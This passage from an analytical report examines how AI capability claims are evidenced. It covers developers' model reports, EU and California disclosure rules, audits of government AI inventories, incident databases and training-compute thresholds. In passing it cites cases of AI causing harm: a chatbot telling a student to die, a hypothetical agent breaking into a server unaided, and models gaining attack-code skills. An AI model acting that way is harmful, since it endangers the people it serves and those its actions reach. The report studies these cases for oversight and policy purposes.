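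The best-reported test in the o3 report met at least part of 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best-reported test in the Opus 4 report met at least part of 11 of 23, and the one in the Gemini report 5 of 19. Some criteria, such as those for human and automatic marking, are alternatives that never apply to the same test, so Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria overall. Between them, the three reports partly or fully met 16 of these and met none of the other seven. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion.

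Three examples show how such omissions can affect a reader's judgment:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the others. (For one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so that comparison favours the model.)
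- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators had both models find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The creators published their recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but the easier version had hidden an improvement.
- Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but printed none of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only the recall of facts.

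The three companies had some of the most detailed reports at the time, so the results probably make the industry look better than it was. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard they applied, and they acknowledge that others might grade the same reports differently. Their scores are best treated as a baseline for 2025. No STREAM scores for model reports from 2026 seem to be public, so it is unclear whether reporting has improved.

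### More recent figures on developers' reporting

Two studies from 2026 cover more models in less depth. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5%. The study doesn't account for chance, which may explain some of these differences.

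Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 combinations for which both the developer and an outsider had published a score. They checked for basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. On average, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' entries none. But DeepSeek states several settings in its V4 report, so the database may miss information that developers publish elsewhere.

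Türkoğlu (*The novelty exposed*, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, dated between 2020 and 2026. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. Developers reran the rival models in a common setup in only eight reports, and eight reports included any test by a third party. An accurate copied score can still mislead, because the rival model may have been tested with a different prompt or budget. Türkoğlu used language models to extract this information. A program confirmed that the passages the models quoted exist, but no person has yet checked the models' work.

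### From test results to a claim of safety

Developers also use their own tests to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Such an argument needs a result, a threshold and a reason to believe that a model below the threshold can't do serious harm. Critics accept that developers publish results but argue that the threshold and the reason are often missing.

OpenAI wrote in its report on o3 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI may have had good reasons to conclude that o3 was still below its danger threshold, but it didn't explain them. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet help enough at key stages of making a weapon, but it didn't state which scores would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for many individual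 tests but, as Reed and colleagues point out, could have explained more clearly how it combined the results into a judgment of risk.

Companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and Reed and colleagues think this can be justified while the science is young. They ask developers to publish in advance an example of the evidence that would point to a higher risk, and to revise it if they learn something new, but they don't ask for binding thresholds.

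The industry describes its practice in terms that its critics would largely accept. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account by an association of AI developers, assessments should relate results to specific threats and give clear reasons for conclusions about risk. It describes three common approaches:

- A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model is consistently weaker on relevant tests, the developer infers that it is safe too.
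- A bottleneck assessment looks for a skill that experts believe stands between a novice and serious harm, such as laboratory technique. If the model can't supply the skill, the obstacle remains.
- A threat simulation covers a large part of the harmful process, for example through an uplift study.

The relative approach takes the least effort, but it is only as good as the original judgment about the older model. The bottleneck approach depends on experts having identified the right obstacle. A threat simulation doesn't need that assumption, but it takes more time and people. The forum describes how members work in general and doesn't show that any particular report meets its standard.

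Developers' incentives also differ between the two uses of testing. A high score on a coding benchmark helps to sell a model, while a low score on a weapons test makes it easier to release, so a developer may benefit from careless elicitation on the weapons test. Google DeepMind once recalculated a score for AI research skills after allowing several attempts per task, and it rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, success on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Neither case shows bad faith, but assessors should ask for more evidence behind a low score because poor elicitation can reduce scores this much.

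### What developers know and governments don't

Developers can produce evidence that is hard for anyone else to get. They can test a closed model months before release, while there is still time to change it, and compare versions that outsiders never see. They can also remove safeguards, which outside testers can do only with the company's permission. In its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI states that it ran its evaluations without system-level safeguards to examine the model's underlying behaviour.

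Developers may also know best how to use their own models, as the effect of Z.ai's mathematics prompt on GLM-5.2's scores suggests. DeepSeek could take coding tasks from the daily work of more than 50 engineers and ask 85 of its staff whether V4 Pro was ready to be their main coding model. About half said yes, and 39% leaned towards yes. They had used the model for real work, which most testers haven't done, but they were judging their employer's product.

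The same access gives companies control over what governments learn, which the United Nations panel describes as an information asymmetry. Companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without independent testing like that done on medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

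This applies most to closed models and unreleased models. But even with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, CAISI couldn't see the developer's internal results or unreleased versions.

Developers report almost nothing on the environmental, privacy and labour effects of their models, according to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). Outsiders fill part of this gap, but some of that work requires the companies' data. For example, they can't estimate the environmental impact of a model's energy use if the data centre's operator won't disclose the centre's location.

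### What the law requires companies to disclose

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to keeping documentation of their models up to date and giving relevant information to companies that build on them (European Commission, 2025). The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). Before placing such a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on the risks it has identified, its analysis and the measures it has taken, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

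The code also requires independent external evaluations. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption relies partly on benchmark comparisons, so it has the same weakness as the industry's relative assessments.

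California's law, SB 53, relies on publication. Every developer of a frontier model must post a transparency report when it releases a new model. DLA Piper (2025) lists the minimum contents, which include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, none of which is evidence of what the model can do. Large developers, which ZwillGen defines as those with annual revenues above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far third parties were involved. They can do this in an ordinary system card.

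A large developer can therefore comply by stating that no third party was involved. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The final law does not require them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited, and asks whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

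Penalties make some claims more credible. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the law. In the EU, the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that expects a regulator to rerun its tests has a stronger reason to report the results accurately.

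The threat of a fine does less to stop developers from choosing favorable tests. A developer can publish accurate scores from tests chosen to suit its model, and it would be difficult to prove that the choice was misleading. An outside evaluator who picks the tests is a better safeguard, if readers can see the results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires disclosure to the public, while the comparable EU duties require it to regulators. The AI Office may therefore receive better evidence than Californians do, but people outside the office can't use that evidence to check a company's public claims.

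## Institutional records

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes a few lines on Z.ai's finances. According to CAISI, the company's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public to $65 billion on 17 July 2026, and its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. Figures like these usually come from institutional records rather than tests.

A record can establish that someone bought a system, used it or was harmed by it, but usually not how well the system performs, because the people who made the record weren't measuring that.

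### An auditor's test for records

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes auditing standards known as the Yellow Book. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision*, covers performance audits beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Under GAO's *Requirements*, auditors need evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate.

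Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. Auditors need enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that a finding is reasonable, but a large volume doesn't make up for poor quality. Appropriateness is the quality of evidence and has three parts. Evidence is relevant if it has a logical connection to the question, valid if it represents what it is supposed to represent, and reliable if it is consistent and verifiable.

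GAO also considers auditors' own observations and calculations generally more reliable than indirect evidence, original documents more reliable than copies, and evidence from an unbiased third party more reliable than evidence from the audited organisation's management. CAISI's assessments aren't audits, so the Yellow Book doesn't bind the agency, but the same criteria work for any record.

Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million is relevant to the company's size but has almost no relevance to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Revenue is a valid measure of sales but not of use, since people can run Z.ai's open-weight models without paying the company. Reliability is the figure's weakest point, because CAISI gives no source for it. One year's figure is sufficient to show the company's size, but the claim that revenue doubled each year from 2022 to 2025 requires figures for all four years.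 If that claim is correct, revenue in 2022 was about $13 million.

An auditor who finds a weakness in the evidence can look for corroboration, narrow the question, disclose the limitation or report the weakness as a finding. In this case, a footnote to the accounts would be enough.

Z.ai's market value is even less informative about the model. Investors valued the company at $65 billion, about 620 times its 2025 revenue, mostly because of what they expected it to earn later.

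Filings with a regulator are more reliable than most company statements, because a company may be liable for misstatements in them. But companies write them for investors, which limits what they contain. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched harmful AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies that provided or used the systems. In half of the 1,901 incidents for which they had filings from before and after, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of news. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%.

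Language models did most of the classification, though they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample. The matching was also generous, because a general sentence about a company's AI could count as disclosure. The absence of a disclosure from a filing is therefore poor evidence that a system has caused no harm.

### Downloads and other counts of use

NIST's 2025 announcement on DeepSeek listed adoption, performance, cost and security as areas in which the company's models lagged behind American ones. It also reported that DeepSeek downloads had risen nearly 1,000%, or almost elevenfold, but didn't give the number they rose from. Auditors prefer original documents partly because details can change when others repeat them. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, for example, changed "nearly" to "more than".

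CAISI's own data show how little downloads reveal about capability. CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking with other open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss:

| Measure | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 83.8% | 71.2% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 56.2% | 42.6% | 25.4% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40.0% | 49.5% | 16.7% |
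| Downloads in the first month (Kimi K2 Thinking = 1) | 1 | More than 20 | About 10 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat R1 on all eight of CAISI's benchmarks and gpt-oss on seven, yet it had far fewer downloads than either. Ranking the three models by downloads would have put the strongest one last. People choose models for reasons besides capability. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free, adaptable, relatively cheap to run and good enough for many purposes.

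Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. Stanford HAI points out that no central source records all use of open models, because people can run them on any suitable computer. A single download can represent very different amounts of use: CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face just to test it, while another organisation might serve a million customers from one copy. Download counts exclude people who use a model through its developer's website.

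Another common measure is the number of derivatives, which are models made by modifying an existing one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. This is good evidence that developers build on Qwen, but it doesn't show how many of those derivatives people use.

The United Nations panel's preliminary report states, under the heading "Capabilities and adoption", that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. That figure measures adoption, so the panel needs other evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

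### Government inventories of AI use

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. GAO audits have found serious gaps in these inventories.

In March 2026 GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory as of June 2025. The "active" uses included 77 that were still in development. GAO found at least one problem with the information in 62 entries. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or stage of development. The IRS had also left out some AI obtained through contractors, including tools for building criminal cases and the AI that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities.

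These gaps can distort trends. The IRS inventory seems to have grown nearly thirteenfold in three years, from ten AI uses in August 2022 to 126. But GAO found 43 projects that had begun before August 2022 and didn't appear in the inventory until 2023 or later. Including them raises the 2022 count to at least 53 and lowers the growth to about 2.4-fold, so part of the apparent growth came from recording existing projects late. The 2.4-fold figure is approximate because the rules about what counts as AI changed and the IRS later removed some entries.

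The IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations but disputed some of its findings about individual entries. For example, the IRS had listed a tool that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code as one use, but GAO thought they should be two. A count of "AI uses" therefore depends partly on how an agency divides up its software.

The Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, although requirements to do so had been in development since 2020. Its officials couldn't tell GAO why it hadn't published one earlier. The inventory listed seven uses, but according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, officials said that these were "not close to full implementation". An inventory entry may therefore describe a use that is only planned.

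The problem extends beyond two agencies. When GAO examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, only five had given comprehensive information about every use. GAO's own statistics depend on such records. In July 2025 GAO announced that agencies' use of generative AI had increased ninefold in a year. The review behind this figure used inventories from 11 agencies and none from the Department of Defense, which is exempt. "Agencies reported nine times as many uses" would have been more accurate. GAO was more careful in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), writing that agencies "reportedly" more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024.

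### A testing agreement is not a test result

CAISI has signed memoranda of understanding with leading AI developers. According to a presentation by NIST (2026), such agreements allow CAISI to access models before and after release, share its results confidentially, and try to break a model's safeguards without violating the company's terms of service.

A signed testing agreement with CAISI is good evidence that a company consented to testing. It does not show that CAISI tested a particular model, that the tests covered the danger in question, or that the results were reassuring. A briefing for ministers that cites the agreement and concludes that the government has checked the company's latest model also needs evidence of all three, and the results may remain confidential.

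A count of tests has the same weakness. It measures how much testing an agency has done, but not the results or the range of models tested. Forty completed evaluations could mean that every model passed or that every model failed, and they could cover 40 models or several versions of a few.

### Incident reports

An incident report can be strong evidence about a single event. If investigators establish that an agent broke into a server without human help, they have also shown that it can do so under those conditions. It is much harder to work out from a collection of reports how often such events happen.

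The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, and it also requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report them. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the EU's Code of Practice called for reports to include the chain of events, as far as the company could reconstruct it, and an analysis of the causes, including the outputs that contributed. A regulator could learn far more from such a report than from a news story. But Allmendinger and colleagues note that the duty for high-risk systems doesn't include telling the public.

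Outsiders therefore rely mostly on public databases. The largest source in Allmendinger and colleagues' study was the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports about the same event. It covers both incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could. Its raw total is therefore not a count of harmful incidents, and the researchers had to check whether each entry involved actual harm and whether AI had contributed, then remove duplicates.

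Even a clean count isn't a rate. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, identify three factors that affect it, which can be written as

recorded incidents = incidents per use × number of uses × share that reaches the database

If the number of recorded incidents doubles, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may be paying more attention, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

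The last factor can change quickly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps: someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise AI's role, make a record and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. If half of the incidents reaching each step passed it, 1.6% would enter the database. If 60% passed each step, 4.7% would, and the count would roughly triple without any change in the number of incidents.

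Incident databases are more likely to record dramatic, obviously AI-related harms to English-speaking victims. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, warns that databases probably undercount slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce an event that anyone would report.

Driverless cars are a rare example of AI whose use is measured well. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and its records include the miles driven, so researchers can calculate incidents per mile. Abraham and colleagues also had data on 75 incidents from a public database, covering July 2014 to February 2025. These incidents had generated 565 media reports, so counting reports instead of incidents would have inflated the total more than sevenfold. The average reporting delay was 170 days, so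 the most recent months in such a database tend to look safer than they were.

Abraham and colleagues had no measure for deepfakes equivalent to miles driven, so they used the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular software projects, which is only loosely related to how many deepfakes people make. They conclude that current reporting doesn't allow exact estimates of how likely harm is, and propose that experts instead judge whether a type of incident is, for instance, rare, expanding or persistent. This is more realistic, but it replaces a calculation with expert opinion. Better denominators would have to come from the organisations that use AI. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with these organisations to get their private audit data, and also discusses logs of near misses, which are failures caught before they did damage.

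### Records that nobody keeps or shares

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) examines why such data are scarce. For the report, CAISI held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Much of this is testimonial evidence in the Yellow Book's terms, so it is better for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are.

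Each participant sees only part of what happens. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the company that built a product on it records this and reports it back. That company may know little about how the model works. Employers can't see what their staff do with AI on personal accounts. Activity logs would fill some of these gaps, but they may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

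Each incident database has its own criteria, and workshop participants weren't sure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also complained that monitoring depends too much on news coverage. Rao and colleagues document these problems but don't set a standard for fixing them.

### Adding tests to procurement

IRS procurement officials told GAO that contract documents focus on the performance the agency wants and may not mention AI at all. A contract can show what a supplier promised, but an agency needs to test the product to find out whether it delivers that performance.

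An agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for the federal government, supports USAi, a GSA platform on which agencies can try out and use AI tools. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two agencies will develop guidelines for assessing systems before agencies adopt them and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA says CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal work. These tests could be more relevant to a buyer than a general benchmark. A tax office, for example, could find out how well a model summarises the office's own documents.

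GSA also wants agencies to adopt AI faster, so it has some interest in favourable results. Neither agency has said that it will publish the scores or that a product must pass a test before the government buys it. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's updates included the agreement but no test results from the platform.

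## Computing power, money and other inputs

Some institutional records describe the inputs to an AI system, not what it can do. They show how many chips a company bought, what it spent on data centres or how many researchers it employs. The input that laws rely on most is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model.

Assessors use inputs as a substitute for capability partly because computing operations are easier to count than abilities. Before training starts, when there is no model to test, a developer also knows roughly how many operations the training will need. And on average, more computing has produced better models.

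Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured that last relationship. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale and compared it with training compute. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, they fitted

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computing and b reflects the quality of the training methods. The average k was 0.168, so using ten times as many operations adds about 0.39 units if the methods stay the same. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5. Training compute is therefore informative, but b differs between developers and rises over time.

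### What the legal thresholds do

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users or its benchmark results. Developers of systemic-risk models have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

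President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher. Developers whose training runs exceeded it had to tell the US government about those runs, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so its drafters evidently didn't think that operations alone measured danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

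A developer that crosses one of these thresholds must produce evidence, which may show that the model is weak. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and treats which companies to cover as a design choice. An official assessment can therefore report that a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations and has a certain legal status, but it shouldn't present either fact as a finding about what the model can do.

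### Leading models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published an article on how to measure progress in frontier AI. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that outsiders usually overestimate how much computing power goes into the company's models, 机器之心 reports.

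A model could therefore have the highest benchmark scores in the world and still fall below the threshold in California's law. Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. That is a forecast, whereas the statement about the 2026 models is Anthropic's claim about its own records. Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret those records, because it has called since June for lowering the legal threshold to 10^25.

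Outside estimates rest on much thinner evidence, as one example shows. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov explained how he had revised his own estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Anthropic doesn't publish their size, so he had worked partly from the profit it probably makes on running them. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

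where active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Nesov's assumptions before and after Anthropic's disclosure give these results:

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

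The total fell by a factor of four, although neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. Nesov ties the amount of training text to the number of parameters, so any error in the parameter count affects the total twice. He chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's claim, so the revised figure doesn't independently confirm it. He also points out that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26.

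An error of this size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. An assessor who uses an outside estimate should report its assumptions and a range, and should not infer the model's capability from the estimate.

### The same capability for less computing

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods. Researchers usually measure such progress by how much less computing is needed to reach a fixed result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times fewer operations, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year.

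Ho and colleagues found a much faster rate for language models. In their formula, b rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models. To get the same improvement from computing alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as many operations. The table shows what a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would need later, at this rate and at the rates implied by two of the Llama generations:

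| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (from Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 20 times (from Llama 3.1) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 |

At the central rate, matching a model just above the EU's threshold today would take about a thirty-sixth of the threshold's computing power in two years. But the rate is very uncertain. When Ho and colleagues include the statistical error within each generation, the range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain per year. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

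The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many techniques help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by four at 10^25. A small laboratory may therefore gain less than the table suggests.

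Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress in an experiment with small models. They trained models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or a little under two times a year. The experiment covered only the first stage of training and left out whatever companies keep secret, so it doesn't refute the sixfold estimate. It does show that counting operations misses data quality, a separate input that is harder to measure.

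### What further training did for GLM-5.3

Z.ai's two most recent models come close to a natural experiment. According to the company's page for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain comes from post-training. The base model is the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. These are some of the gains that Z.ai lists:

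| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work; a rating) | 1508 | 1769 | Artificial Analysis, an independent tester |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 | The benchmark's official evaluation service |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 46.2 | 66.9 | Z.ai |
| CyberGym (finding known vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 | Z.ai, at least for GLM-5.3 |

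An outside body has confirmed the first gain, which is large. If the rating works like a chess rating, a 261-point lead means judges would prefer GLM-5.3's work to GLM-5.2's about 82% of the time. The Toolathlon scores also come from outside Z.ai. The other results are Z.ai's own claims, although the Japanese institute's finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code supports the claim that its cyber capabilities improved.

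The size of the ExploitBench gain is less certain. Z.ai's score of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 matches the one in the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, so the company may have copied it. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai used the agent software Claude Code and the best-of-three rule, so some of the 30 points could come from a more generous setup.

Even so, the two models differ too much for the base model to be a good guide to capability. Counting only pretraining operations would give both the same figure. The experiment doesn't show that computing is unimportant, because post-training uses computing too and Z.ai's page gives no total for it. How a developer uses the operations also matters. Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's cyber skills as "emergent" and says they grew faster than expected, but the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments,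 according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

The same problem affects a more refined measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better data and methods. But as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for three OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

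| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model.

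### Comparing companies and countries

Spending is an even less direct guide to capability than the number of operations. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A single training run probably accounts for very little of that. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. The rest can go to serving customers, running experiments, generating artificial training data and testing ideas that fail, so a company may double its spending only because it has twice as many users.

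For countries, the United Nations panel's preliminary report gives two widely used comparisons, both for 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The United States had five times as much of this computing power as China but produced only 1.7 times as many notable models. Neither ratio shows how capable the models are, and nobody could have worked out CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro from the two countries' 75% and 15% shares of computing power. The computing figures also record where the known machines are, not who uses them. A developer can rent computers abroad, and a government may not disclose its own.

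Counts of scientific papers have similar limits. They show that researchers in a country are active, but not whether its companies can turn the research into a working system.

Assessing what people do with a country's AI systems is a step beyond assessing what those systems can do. The UN panel describes a chain of five stages, and the last column of the table below adds evidence that would suit each one.

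| Stage | Meaning | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | What AI systems can do | Tests |
| Access | Who is able to use them | Availability of cloud services and downloadable models |
| Adoption | Organisations build AI into their work | Surveys and usage logs |
| Diffusion | AI spreads, unevenly, across firms, sectors and countries | The same data, broken down by group |
| Economic outcomes | Productivity, jobs and markets change | Employment, wage and output records |

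Chips, money and staff come before or at the first stage, so using them as evidence about the last stage ignores the stages in between. A country without large computing clusters can still get access by renting a model or downloading an open one. Even with plenty of access, a country may benefit little if its companies lack skills, usable data or a reason to change how they work.

The panel's example from India shows how much the later stages matter. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients it identified. Without those clinics, the same software would have achieved much less, but a tally of computing power would have been the same.

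Outcomes can also differ between rich countries with access to the same products. The panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and near-zero effects on jobs, hours and wages in Denmark. It takes this difference as evidence that institutions affect the result. That is plausible, but the American figure covers one age group and the panel gives no age limit for the Danish finding, so some of the difference may come from who the researchers studied.

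### When inputs are good evidence

Inputs are a sensible basis for deciding what to test. An agency that can run only a few evaluations a month might start with the developers that have the most computing power. It should also watch for models like GLM-5.3, which improved a lot without a new base model.

Inputs can also limit what is feasible. A company with 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example would need more than nine months for a training run of 10^25 operations. If it bought them three months ago, it can't have completed such a run on them. To draw a conclusion about capability from this, an assessor also needs an assumption about efficiency. In a hypothetical case from Nesov, if Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10^26 to match it. But someone who only wants to use a capable model can download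 one, and counting their chips can't rule that out.

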